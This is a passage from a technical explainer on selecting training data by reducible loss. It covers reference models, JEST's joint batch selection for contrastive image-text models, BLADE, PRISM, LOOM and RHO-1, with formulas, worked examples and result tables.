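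If the reference model is too small, the program rejects valid but difficult examples along with the mislabelled ones. If most labels in a sample of rejected candidates are correct and the learner's loss on those candidates stays high, the reference model is probably too weak.

### Curating the reference model's data

Evans and colleagues trained their reference models on better data than the learner's. They compared three levels of curation of the WebLI collection. Each reference model trained for 10 epochs on its subset and then guided a JEST learner's selection from the large pool.

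| Curation | Pairs in the subset | Filters | Gain over uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | About 1 billion | Match between image and caption | 0.3% |
| Moderate | About 300 million | Match or text quality | 1.5% |
| Strong | About 100 million | Match, text quality and image quality | 2.7% |

The gains are in average performance on classifying ImageNet photos and on COCO, a test of matching photos with captions. Stronger curation produced weaker reference models on these tests but better learners. The reference models were weaker partly because stricter filters leave less data. Over 10 epochs, the strongly curated model saw about a tenth as many examples as the weakly curated one.

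The result for weak curation indicates how much selecting by reducible loss helps without a better target. That reference model's data were similar to the learner's own pool, which had also passed a loose filter for how well images matched their captions. The model could still give low scores to unpredictable pairs, but less reliably because it had probably trained on many of the candidates. The gain was only 0.3%, which suggests that most of JEST's advantage in this comparison came from the curated data.

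However, a stronger reference model can help when the training data stay the same. Evans and colleagues trained five more reference models on the strongly curated subset, using between 250 million and 3 billion examples, counting repeats. Better reference models produced better learners, until the benefit levelled off at about 1 billion examples. They then enlarged the curated set to about 600 million pairs, with new machine-written captions for images whose original captions matched poorly, and both the reference models and the learners improved again. Test accuracy is therefore useful for comparing reference models trained on the same data, but can be misleading when the data differ.

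A reference model trained on well-curated data also makes it less important to filter the learner's pool. With uniform sampling, replacing filtered WebLI with the unfiltered collection lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 69.4%. With JEST and the enlarged reference set, the same change lowered accuracy only from 76.9% to 76.7%.

The learner can also become more general than its reference model. This table compares a reference model trained on the enlarged set, a JEST learner guided by that set, and SigLIP, a standard model of the same kind trained with uniform sampling:

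| Model | Examples seen | ImageNet | COCO, image to caption | COCO, caption to image | Birds | Cars | Mean of 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 76.7 | 65.2 | 47.4 | 75.5 | 92.0 | 76.4 |
| Reference model | 5 billion | 67.1 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 70.2 |
| JEST learner | 4 billion | 76.9 | 70.3 | 53.3 | 80.4 | 89.5 | 78.2 |

The reference model is a specialist that beats SigLIP by about 9 points on both COCO tests but scores lower on the other six. The learner keeps more than half of the COCO advantage and avoids most of the deficits on the other tests, probably because it trains on a much wider range of pairs than the reference model does.

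The learner inherits some of the reference model's weaknesses. It trails SigLIP most on recognising car models, which is also where the reference model does worst relative to SigLIP. But the reference model is weak on birds too, and there the learner beats SigLIP by 5 points. Poorly chosen reference data may therefore lower scores on only a few tests while the average still improves.

### Reference models larger than the learner

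Earlier methods mostly used reference models no larger than the learner, both to save compute and because researchers expected a large model to favour examples a small learner could not learn. *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) instead used large reference models to select data for small learners that need little compute at inference. Its method, ACID, selects batches in the same way as JEST.

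Their argument is that this kind of selection works like knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives the correct caption of image $x$, and $q(x)$ the learner's probability. If the program draws examples using only the reference model's loss, so that easier examples are more likely, the chance of drawing $x$ is proportional to $p(x)$. The learner's expected training loss is then

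$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_x p(x)\,\bigl(-\log q(x)\bigr)$$

where $Z$ makes the selection probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary distillation has the same form but sums over all the captions in the batch, including the wrong ones. Here, the reference model's probability matters only for the caption that the dataset gives as correct. A pair with a wrong caption and $p = 0.01$ counts 80 times less than a good pair with $p = 0.8$.

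Using reducible loss instead makes the chance of selection proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$. A pair with $p = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4 if the learner's probability is 0.2, and a weight of 1 once that probability reaches 0.8. Udandarao and colleagues describe this as distillation on hard examples. They derived the result for a softmax-based loss, but most of their experiments used a sigmoid-based one, so the derivation explains the experiments only approximately.

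Every combination of the three learner sizes and six reference model sizes tested beat uniform sampling. For the two smaller learners, the best reference model was two sizes larger than the learner, and the benefit levelled off beyond that. The biggest learner did best with the largest reference model tested, which was three sizes larger than the learner, so its optimum might be larger still.

ACID's main result is that it also outperformed ordinary distillation, both for all three learner sizes and for large models trained on either of two datasets. It improved on uniform sampling even when the reference model was smaller than the learner, a case where ordinary distillation helped little, if at all.

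The results differ from those of Mindermann and colleagues, who found little benefit from larger reference models. A likely reason is that their classifiers had at most 100 classes, and the reference model mainly had to recognise wrong labels. Matching images with captions involves many more valid but difficult distinctions, which a small reference model may mistake for noise.

If the reference model is too large for the learner, the same examples keep getting high scores because training on them hardly lowers the learner's loss.

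ACID also did badly on 4 of 27 tests, and ordinary distillation beat it on recognising cars and textures. The JEST learner's largest drop in performance was also on cars. ACID's reference models were trained on the same enlarged curated set, which may partly explain its weakness there.

Udandarao and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in ACED. It selects a batch as in ACID, then adds a distillation loss on the same batch. The teacher for this loss is a second large model trained on the broader WebLI collection. Three ACED models averaged 64.0%, 69.7% and 70.9% over the 27 tests. The corresponding MobileCLIP models, which were among the best small models at the time, averaged 63.6%, 67.9% and 69.8% and needed slightly more compute to run.

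### When the learner overtakes the reference model

A fixed reference model can become a problem as the learner improves. Suppose a small reference model has scored three clothing images, and the learner later becomes much better than it:

| Candidate | Reference loss | Learner's loss, early | Score, early | Learner's loss, late | Score, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
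| Hard but learnable | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Mislabelled | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Early on, the ranking is sensible. Later, the hard example ranks last, even though the learner still gives its correct label a probability of only 41% and could improve on it. The mislabelled example ranks first, because the learner is now more confident than the reference model that the label is wrong. Once the learner has overtaken the reference model, the program can therefore select examples it should avoid.

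Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so negative scores are harmful only if the order also changes. On Clothing-1M, the learner passed the reference model's accuracy within two epochs and kept improving, so a reference model can remain useful after the learner has become more accurate.

*BLADE* (2026), a paper on data selection for language models, tracked the scores in RHO-1, a version of reducible-loss selection that uses a fixed reference model to select individual tokens (words or word fragments). Within 3,000 training steps, the scores had shifted towards zero and below, so few tokens still stood out. A developer can check for this by plotting the scores of the selected examples during a run. If most are close to zero or negative, the reference model probably no longer distinguishes useful examples well.

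### Restarting the reference model from the learner: BLADE

BLADE keeps the reference model up to date by regularly replacing it with a copy of the learner and training that copy briefly on validation data. The method comes from a two-level optimisation problem. Let $\alpha_n$ be 1 if the program keeps token $n$ and 0 if it does not, and let $L_{train}(\alpha,w)$ be the average loss on the kept tokens of a model with parameters $w$. The aim is to find the selection that gives the trained model the lowest loss on a validation set:

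$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}(w(\alpha)) \quad\text{where } w(\alpha) \text{ minimises } L_{train}(\alpha,w)$$

Solving this directly would require a complete training run for every possible selection. Some earlier methods instead estimate each example's influence from second derivatives of the loss, which also takes too much compute for large models. BLADE turns the inner problem into a penalty:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,w}\; L_{val}(w) + \lambda\Bigl(L_{train}(\alpha,w) - \min_{u} L_{train}(\alpha,u)\Bigr)$$

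The bracketed expression measures how much worse $w$ does on the kept tokens than the best possible model $u$. It is zero when $w$ is as good as $u$, so a very large $\lambda$ enforces the original condition. In the algorithm, the learner replaces $u$, and $w$ is the reference model, which has to do well on both the validation data and the kept tokens.

The selection $\alpha$ appears only in the brackets, where each kept token adds its loss under the reference model minus its loss under the learner. Minimizing this sum means keeping the tokens with the highest reducible loss. This derivation therefore gives the same score without using Bayes' rule.

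In the experiments, the program repeated three operations:

1. **Copy.** Every 1,000 steps, it replaced the reference model's parameters with the learner's current ones.
2. **Train.** It trained the reference model for 300 steps on the validation data and selected training data, with $\lambda = 1$.
3. **Select.** It froze the reference model and used it for the next 1,000 steps, keeping the 60% of tokens with the highest reducible loss. The other tokens stayed in the text as context but did not count towards the loss.

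Right after copying, the two models are identical, so every score is zero. The 300 steps then lower the reference model's loss on tokens that resemble the validation data, which gives those tokens positive scores. The resulting score is close to the exact RHO-LOSS score, whose second model is trained on both the learner's data and the holdout set.

This works even though Mindermann and colleagues got worse results when they updated their reference model, whose accuracy fell during the run. One reason they gave is that the examples selected for the learner fill gaps in the learner's knowledge, not the reference model's. They suggested occasionally mixing in holdout data. BLADE does this after every copy, and restarting from the learner also removes any drift that has built up.

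*BLADE* tested the method by training existing language models further on 5 billion tokens of web text. The table shows average accuracy on nine maths and science tests, and on eight general tests in a separate experiment:

| Method | Tokens used | TinyLlama-1.1B, maths | Llama-2-7B, maths | TinyLlama-1.1B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 13.4 | 31.4 | 49.5 |
| All candidates | 5 billion | 16.7 | 33.8 | 49.9 |
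| Random selection | 3 billion | 14.7 | 32.3 | 49.6 |
| RHO-1, fixed reference | 3 billion | 25.7 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| BLADE | 3 billion | 29.7 | 43.8 | 51.7 |

A fixed reference model gave most of the gain over random selection on the maths tests. Restarting the reference model added 4.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger one. The fixed-reference results come from the paper's own reimplementation of RHO-1, which may not match the original. Restart intervals between 500 and 2,000 steps gave similar results.

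As with RHO-LOSS on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the comparison with random selection also includes the benefit of extra data. In the maths experiments, the validation set contained maths problems from two instruction datasets, while the candidates were maths-related web pages. The reference model trained on those problems, but none of the comparison models did so directly. The results therefore don't show how much better selection is than adding the problems to the training data.

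*BLADE* proves that the method converges to a point where small changes to the selection bring no further improvement, but its experiments did not meet two of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that $\lambda$ grows with the length of the run, but the experiments fixed it at 1. It also assumes that the selection changes gradually, but the experiments chose a completely new set of tokens for every batch.

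The 7-billion-parameter model was also trained on tokens that BLADE had selected for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. It averaged 37.2 on the maths tests, better than with random selection but well below the 43.8 it reached with its own selection. *BLADE* suggests that the small model may have rejected tokens that were hard for it but learnable for the larger one. The small model also took the learner's place in the score, which the small RHO-LOSS reference models did not, so the result does not isolate the effect of a small reference model.

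A poor validation set is the main risk with BLADE, because every restart steers the learner towards it again. The likely sign is that the model improves only on tests that resemble the validation data. For example, Llama-2-7B scored 22 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than when trained on all candidates, but did not improve on the science and maths questions in MMLU, an exam-style test.

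### Using the learner as its own reference

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, removed the separate reference model altogether. Language models can learn from examples in their prompt without any change to their parameters, and earlier research suggests that this affects their behaviour in a similar way to training on the examples. The program therefore computes the learner's loss on a candidate twice, once normally and once with holdout examples in the prompt. The score is the difference:

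$$s(x,y) = \ell(y\mid x;\theta_t) - \ell(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}_{ho};\theta_t)$$

If a candidate response has a loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.4 when it follows the holdout examples, its score is 0.6. Both losses come from the current learner, so there is no fixed reference model for the learner to surpass. The method only suits models that can learn from a prompt, and it can use far fewer holdout examples than a trained reference model can, because they have to fit in the prompt.

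Zhang and colleagues used the scores to weight the examples in a batch instead of discarding some of them. The lowest score in the batch gets a weight of 0, the highest gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion:

$$w_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

They tested this on fine-tuning with example answers and on two methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They report consistent improvements with little extra compute, but also limitations when the model trains on its own recent outputs and those outputs change quickly.

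The weights are sensitive to outliers. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, but adding a fourth example with a score of 5 reduces the second and third weights to 0.08 and 0.16, so the fourth example dominates the update. The choice of holdout examples can also distort the scores, since a candidate may become easier to predict merely because it has the same format as the prompt. Scoring the same candidates with different holdout examples can reveal this problem. If the ranking changes a lot, the scores depend more on the particular prompt than on how useful the candidates are for training.

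## Selecting a whole batch jointly: JEST

JEST scores a whole training batch by its reducible loss. RHO-LOSS scores each candidate separately, which suits a classifier because its loss on one image hardly depends on the others in the batch. Image-text models compare every image with every caption in the batch, so the loss on one example depends on which other examples are in the batch.

### Contrastive training and the sigmoid loss

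An image-text model has two encoders, one for pictures and one for captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The dot product of two embeddings measures how well a picture and a caption match. Contrastive training raises it for pairs that belong together and lowers it for every other combination in the batch. A batch of 32,768 pairs contains more than a billion of these mismatched combinations.

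Most wrong combinations of image and caption teach the model very little. If a batch contains a photo of a house sparrow and the other captions describe cars and kitchens, the model can find the right caption by recognising a bird. If another caption is "a tree sparrow on a branch", the model has to tell the two species apart. Researchers call a confusing wrong match like this a hard negative, and they were selecting them long before JEST.

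By default, JEST uses the sigmoid loss from SigLIP, which treats each combination as a separate yes-or-no question. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of caption $j$. The model's probability that they belong together is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j+\beta)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that the model learns. The loss on pair $x_i$ in a batch $\mathcal{T}$ is then

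$$\ell(x_i;\theta,\mathcal{T}) = -\log p_{ii} \;-\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T},\,j\neq i}\log(1-p_{ij})$$

The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct caption. The sum grows with every wrong caption to which the model assigns a substantial probability. For example, a correct caption with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a wrong caption with a probability of 0.4 adds 0.51.

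### The reducible loss of a batch

The loss of a batch is the average of these losses. Subtracting the reference model's loss on the same batch gives the batch's reducible loss, where $\theta^*$ stands for the reference model's parameters:

$$s(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\Bigl[\ell(x_i;\theta,\mathcal{T})-\ell(x_i;\theta^*,\mathcal{T})\Bigr]$$

Each bracket is the reducible loss of one example given the rest of the batch. Because the sigmoid loss is a sum over combinations, the brackets break down further. Let $m_{ij}$ be the learner's loss on the combination of picture $i$ and caption $j$, minus the reference model's loss on it. Then

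$$s(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}} m_{ij}$$

The program can therefore arrange the scores of all candidates in a matrix. The diagonal contains each candidate's own score, and the other entries show what two candidates add to the score when they are in the same batch. Choosing a batch means choosing a set of rows and the matching columns so that the entries where they cross have a high total. Evans and colleagues plotted this matrix for real data and found a lot of structure outside the diagonal, which selection by each candidate's own score would miss.

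Computing the matrix takes only one pass through each encoder per candidate, since the entries follow from dot products of the embeddings. RHO-LOSS stores one reference loss per example, but in JEST that loss depends on the rest of the batch, which isn't known in advance. The program therefore stores the reference model's embeddings, which in the standard model size take 768 numbers for the picture and 768 for the caption.

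Subtracting the reference loss also helps with false negatives, which are captions treated as wrong for a picture even though they fit it. If two photos show a dog on a beach, either caption may suit both. The learner's loss stays high when the captions are swapped, so selecting by high loss alone would keep choosing these photos. The reference model's loss is also high, so the difference between the two losses is small.

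Later work on a related kind of model also suggests that batch composition and false negatives matter. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) removed parts of B3, a contrastive training method that builds batches of hard examples and has a separate filter for false negatives. Replacing the hard batches with random ones lowered the overall score on MMEB, an embedding benchmark, from 69.0 to 67.9, while removing the filter lowered it to 68.4.

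### Sampling a batch in 16 chunks

JEST draws its training batch at random and favours batches with high scores:

$$P(\mathcal{T}) \propto \exp\bigl(s(\mathcal{T})\bigr)$$

The program can't apply this rule directly, because the number of ways to choose 32,768 pairs from 163,840 has about 35,600 digits. It builds the batch in chunks instead. With a filtering ratio of 0.8, the procedure is as follows:

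1. The program computes the score matrix for all 163,840 candidates.
2. It draws a first chunk of 2,048 pairs. The probability of drawing a pair is proportional to the exponential of its own score, $m_{ii}$.
3. It rescores the remaining candidates given the pairs already chosen, so that a candidate's score now includes its combinations with those pairs.
4. It draws another 2,048 pairs with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the new scores, and repeats the rescoring and drawing until it has 16 chunks.

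The program draws the pairs within a chunk independently, so it ignores interactions between them. Smaller chunks would capture more of these interactions but require more rounds of rescoring.

Evans and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies the scores by 100 before taking the exponential, a factor that the formula leaves out. A candidate whose score is 0.1 higher than another's is then about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn, compared with 1.1 times under the plain formula. Anyone who reimplements JEST from the formula alone would get a much more random selection.

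### A worked example with four candidates

Suppose the program has to choose two of four pairs. A is a house sparrow, B a sports car, C a tree sparrow, and D a picture with a caption that does not fit. The table shows the score matrix, with pictures in the rows and captions in the columns:

| | Caption A | Caption B | Caption C | Caption D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Picture A** | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
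| **Picture B** | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Picture C** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Picture D** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The 1.0 for A means that the learner is much worse than the reference model at recognising the correct caption. For instance, the learner might give it a probability of 0.3 and the reference model 0.8. The 0.4 for picture A with caption C is for a mismatched pair. The learner gives this pair a 0.4 probability of being a match and the reference model 0.1, so their losses are 0.51 and 0.11, a difference of 0.4.

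Selection by each pair's own score takes A and B. Their matrix entries add up to 1.9, with nothing from the wrong combinations because the learner never confuses a sparrow with a car. The individual scores of A and C, 1.0 and 0.6, have a lower sum, but their two wrong combinations add 0.8, for a total of 2.4. Dividing by the batch size of two gives batch scores of 0.95 for A and B and 1.2 for A and C, so joint selection prefers the two sparrows, A and C.

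The chunked procedure finds the same batch if it starts with A. Given A, B's score stays at 0.9, C's rises from 0.6 to 1.4, and D's rises from 0.1 to 0.2. With the plain exponential, the procedure then draws C with a probability of 52% and B with 32%, compared with 34% for C and 46% for B without the rescoring. With the factor of 100, it draws C almost every time.

This procedure never removes a pair it has chosen. If C and D together were worth 2.7, a run that started with A would miss the best batch. Gibbs sampling avoids this by repeatedly taking examples out of the batch and redrawing them given the others, but it needs many more rounds. When Evans and colleagues compared the two methods on real candidates, the batch built in 16 chunks had as high a reducible loss as the one from thousands of rounds of Gibbs sampling. Early choices therefore don't seem to do much harm when each chunk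 contains thousands of pairs.

### Accuracy and training speed

In the main test, Evans and colleagues trained an image-text model on 3 billion uniformly sampled examples and measured how soon JEST reached the same performance. Performance was the average of four scores, two on ImageNet and two on COCO. Every run used training batches of 32,768 pairs, and they trained the reference model on their strongly curated set of 100 million pairs.

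| Filtering ratio | Candidates per step | Examples trained on to match the baseline | Candidates scored by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform sampling) | 32,768 | 3 billion | – |
| 0.5 | 65,536 | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| 0.8 | 163,840 | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 0.9 | 327,680 | 0.67 billion | 6.7 billion |

The last column follows from the filtering ratio. JEST needed up to 4.5 times fewer training steps, but the learner processed more than twice as many examples as the baseline trained on. Raising the ratio also has diminishing returns, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the candidates at each step but cuts the remaining steps by only a third.

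When JEST trained on the full 3 billion examples at a filtering ratio of 0.9, its final performance was up to 6% better than the baseline's. Part of this gain comes from the curated reference data. Comparing JEST with one-by-one selection better isolates the effect of choosing examples jointly, because both methods used the same reference model. JEST kept improving as it discarded more candidates, while one-by-one selection by reducible loss did not.

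Evans and colleagues also tried joint selection with the other two scores. When they chose batches with a low reference loss and ignored the learner's loss, joint selection did much better than one-by-one selection, and one-by-one selection lowered performance at high filtering ratios. Reducible loss still gained more from strict filtering. But when they chose batches with a high learner loss, joint selection made the results worse at high ratios, probably because a more thorough search finds more pictures with wrong captions.

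JEST's advantage holds in longer runs and larger models. With the enlarged reference set, its average lead over SigLIP's 40-billion-example run grew from 2.8 points after 4 billion examples to 4.0 points after 10 billion. When classifying ImageNet photos without any labelled examples, a larger JEST model matched SigLIP's accuracy of 80.5% after training on a tenth as many examples. It was ahead by 1.6 and 3.6 points on the two COCO tests, but behind by 1.6 points on ImageNet when given ten labelled examples per class.

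After training on 1.3 billion examples from LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs, JEST had an ImageNet accuracy of 66.8% and a COCO score of 54.8%, compared with 57.2% and 43.3% for SigLIP's uniform sampling. The best offline filter in the comparison reached 65.5% and 48.4% after 5.3 billion examples. Unlike JEST, the offline filters did not have a reference model trained on curated WebLI data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint selection.

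JEST also works with the older softmax loss, in which the probabilities of all the captions in a batch add up to 1 for each picture. The gains over uniform sampling were about the same as with the sigmoid loss. But the softmax probabilities change whenever the batch changes, so the program has to recompute them for every chunk, while with the sigmoid loss it can reuse the same matrix throughout.

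### Unstable training and the effective batch size

With the Adam optimiser's default settings, JEST gave good results at a filtering ratio of 0.5, but a ratio of 0.8 brought no further gain, and the loss curve showed sudden spikes. Evans and colleagues solved this by lowering Adam's $\beta_2$ setting from 0.999 to 0.95.

Adam keeps a running average $v_t$ of the squared gradient for each parameter and divides the step by its square root:

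$$v_t = \beta_2\,v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. With 0.95, it covers about 20. The difference matters when gradients suddenly grow. If they become ten times as large and stay that way, then after ten steps the optimiser with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ still takes steps about 7 times their normal size, while with 0.95 they are down to about 1.6 times. (This calculation leaves out Adam's other running average, which smooths the gradient itself.)

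SigLIP training had shown similar spikes at larger batch sizes under uniform sampling, and the same change to $\beta_2$ had helped. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that strict selection raises the effective batch size. On this view, 32,768 selected pairs provide about as much information about the gradient as a much larger random batch, because most of the pairs JEST leaves out would have contributed little.

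They tested this by fixing the candidate batch at about 160,000 pairs and shrinking the training batch. Performance fell steadily with uniform sampling but much more slowly with JEST, and halving JEST's training batch from 32,768 to 16,384 pairs made no noticeable difference. A developer might therefore save steps or memory by combining a large candidate batch with a smaller training batch.

The test does not fully separate the two effects. With a fixed candidate batch, halving the training batch also raises the filtering ratio from 0.8 to 0.9, so stricter selection may have made up for the loss of examples. The spikes could also plausibly occur because JEST fills the batch with combinations that the learner gets wrong, which produce larger gradients than random ones whatever the effective batch size. The suggestion is still useful, since learning rates and optimiser settings tuned for uniform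 sampling may not suit a run with strict selection.

### Joint selection by gradients

In an ordinary classifier or language model, the batch loss is an average of losses that each depend on one example. The score matrix is then diagonal, and the batch with the highest reducible loss consists of the candidates with the highest individual scores, so JEST's objective is equivalent to RHO-LOSS's.

The examples still interact through the update. If two candidates have almost the same gradient, training on both is much like giving one of them twice the weight. If their gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel out. The dot products of the gradients, $K_{ij} = g_i\cdot g_j$, form a matrix that describes these interactions, and several selection methods use it to choose a batch. Two similar maths problems are largely redundant here, whereas in JEST two similar sparrows make a contrastive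 batch more instructive.

#### PRISM

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, choose a small training batch whose weighted gradient is close to the gradient of the whole candidate batch. Their method needs neither a reference model nor held-out data. It first rescales the gradients in roughly the way Adam would, and then measures how well candidate $j$ can stand in for candidate $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,K_{ij})^2}{K_{jj}}$$

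$s_{ij}$ is the squared length of the part of $g_i$ that points in the direction of $g_j$. For example, if $g_i = (3,4)$ and $g_j = (1,0)$, then $s_{ij}$ is 9, while the full squared length of $g_i$ is 25. If the gradients are at right angles or point in opposing directions, $s_{ij}$ is zero.

The program starts with an empty batch and adds one candidate at a time, always the one that most increases the total

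$$F(\mathcal{T}) = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\max_{j\in\mathcal{T}} s_{ij}$$

so each candidate counts through its best stand-in. A near-copy of a selected example adds almost nothing. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the highest possible total. Each selected example then gets a weight according to how much of the other gradients it represents. In the example above, candidate $i$ adds 3 to the weight of $j$, because 3 times $g_j$ is the closest match to $g_i$ in that direction.

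An older approach, Euclidean facility location, uses the distance between gradients instead. It can select too many outliers, because an outlier with a very large gradient is far from everything else and only the outlier itself can represent it well. When Tang and colleagues kept half of the candidates, outliers made up 28.4% of this approach's selection and 3.7% of PRISM's.

They fine-tuned four language models and kept 8 of 16 candidates at each step. The table also includes GREATS, which favours candidates whose gradients agree with those of a few held-out examples, here five from the target task:

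| Model and test | All 16 | Random 8 | Euclidean facility location | PRISM | GREATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU (perplexity, lower is better) | 5.84 | 6.42 | 5.61 | 5.14 | 4.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH (%) | 54.2 | 51.8 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 56.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA (F1) | 0.518 | 0.489 | 0.602 | 0.631 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K (%) | 74.6 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 76.8 |

PRISM beat full-batch training, which uses all the candidates, on all four tests, and it beat GREATS on two of them. It did worse than full-batch training early in a run where an untuned base model had to learn an unfamiliar chat format. After 300 steps on dialogue summaries, PRISM scored 0.148 and full-batch training scored 0.214. After 1,000 steps, PRISM was ahead, 0.376 to 0.341. Tang and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 steps of ordinary training before selection begins in such cases.

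#### Leave-one-out gradient matching

Chen and colleagues argue that the gradient of the candidate batch is the wrong target. A perfect match would only reproduce the update from training on all the candidates, including the noise from having drawn these particular ones. Their method, LOOM, aims for $\mu$, the average gradient over the whole training distribution. For selected examples with weights $w_j$, the squared error is

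$$\Bigl\|\sum_j w_j g_j-\mu\Bigr\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}w_i w_j K_{ij} \;-\; 2\sum_j w_j\,(g_j\cdot\mu) \;+\; \|\mu\|^2$$

The program knows everything here that depends on the weights except $g_j\cdot\mu$, the agreement between an example and the true average. Matching the candidate batch amounts to estimating it as the average of $K_{ij}$ over all $B$ candidates. That average includes $K_{jj}$, the example's agreement with itself, which is large whenever the gradient is large. LOOM leaves this term out:

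$$c_j = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}$$

Suppose three of four candidates have the gradient $(1,0)$ and the fourth, which is mislabeled, has $(0,10)$. With the self-term, the estimates are 0.75 for each good example and 25 for the bad one. Without it, they are 0.67 and 0. The estimate without the self-term is correct on average because the other candidates are independent draws from the same data.

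A small batch can then do better than the whole candidate batch if some gradients are much noisier than others. Chen and colleagues derive the exact condition for a simplified model in which every gradient is $\mu$ plus random noise. An example's signal-to-noise ratio is $\|\mu\|^2$ divided by the average squared length of its noise. Selecting the best half reduces the error if the mean ratio in that half is more than twice the harmonic mean of all the ratios. With ratios of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the two means are 4 and 1.6, so selecting the best half reduces the error. With 2, 2, 1 and 1, they are 2 and 1.33, so using all four examples is better. On real fine-tuning batches, the mean in the best half was between 2 and 6 times the harmonic mean.

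The table shows average accuracy over four tasks when each method kept 64 of 128 candidates:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 candidates | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| RHO-LOSS with a larger reference model | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| Four methods that match the candidate batch | 53.4–54.2 | 67.7–68.5 |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

Putting the self-term back into LOOM lowered the Llama average by 2.8 points, to 53.7, so most of the gain depends on removing that term. When Chen and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers with answers to other questions, 3.6% of the examples LOOM selected were corrupted, compared with 43.6% for high-loss selection.

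Discarding examples, however, contributed little to the accuracy gain. A version of LOOM that kept all 128 candidates and only changed their weights scored 56.6, slightly above the standard version. Giving the 64 selected examples equal weights lowered the score by 0.7 points. LOOM's success is therefore better evidence for weighting examples by how noisy their gradients are than for training on fewer of them.

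LOOM depends on the other candidates being a fair sample of what the learner should learn. If the batch contains near-copies of a bad example, the copies support one another and the correction fails. LOOM also underweights examples from rare sources for the same reason. When Chen and colleagues combined four training sets, LOOM underweighted the smallest, which made up 5% of the data, until they computed separate targets for each source.

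The two papers report conflicting results for methods that match the candidate batch. Chen and colleagues found that none of these methods, including a version of facility location, beat full-batch training on average, as their theory predicts. Tang and colleagues found that Euclidean facility location beat full-batch training on all four tests, and that PRISM, which also matches the candidate batch, did so by a wider margin. The same research group produced both papers, and all six people who wrote *PRISM* also co-wrote the paper on LOOM.

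Differences in the experiments may explain the conflict. The LOOM comparison mostly trained and tested on the same kind of task, while *PRISM* trained on mixed collections of instructions and tested on specific skills. The theory limits how closely such a method can follow the average gradient of the training data, but the method could still do better on a test that differs from those data if its imperfect match happens to favour useful examples. Running both methods on the same data with the same batch sizes would test this directly.

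## Adapting the score to language models and reinforcement learning

An image classifier has one loss per image, but a language model has one per token because it predicts each token from the text before it. A document's loss is the average over its tokens, so a program can select single tokens or whole documents. In reinforcement learning, it can select stored experiences or the tasks a model trains on.

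### Selecting tokens: RHO-1

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) began by measuring how the loss on individual tokens changes in ordinary training. They trained TinyLlama-1.1B further on 15 billion tokens from maths-related web pages and tracked about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26% of them. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

Their method, RHO-1, applies reducible loss to each token. The score of token $x_i$ is the learner's loss minus the reference model's, both given the preceding text $x_{<i}$:

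$$s(x_i) = \ell(x_i\mid x_{<i};\theta_t) - \ell(x_i\mid x_{<i};\theta^*)$$

The program ranks the tokens in a batch by this score and averages the learner's loss over the top 60% or 70% only. The learner still reads the whole text. For example, suppose a web page contains "If x + 3 = 7, then x = 4. Posted by Bob." and the program has to keep three of these five tokens:

| Token | Learner's loss | Reference model's loss | Reducible loss |
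|---|---|---|---|
| then | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| x | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Posted | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Bob | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |

RHO-1 keeps "then", "x" and "4". High-loss selection would keep "Bob", "Posted" and "4", even though nothing in the text makes the name predictable. The rejected tokens stay in the input as context for later tokens, so a token's reference loss doesn't depend on which other tokens RHO-1 selects. The program can therefore compute all the reference losses before the run, as in RHO-LOSS.

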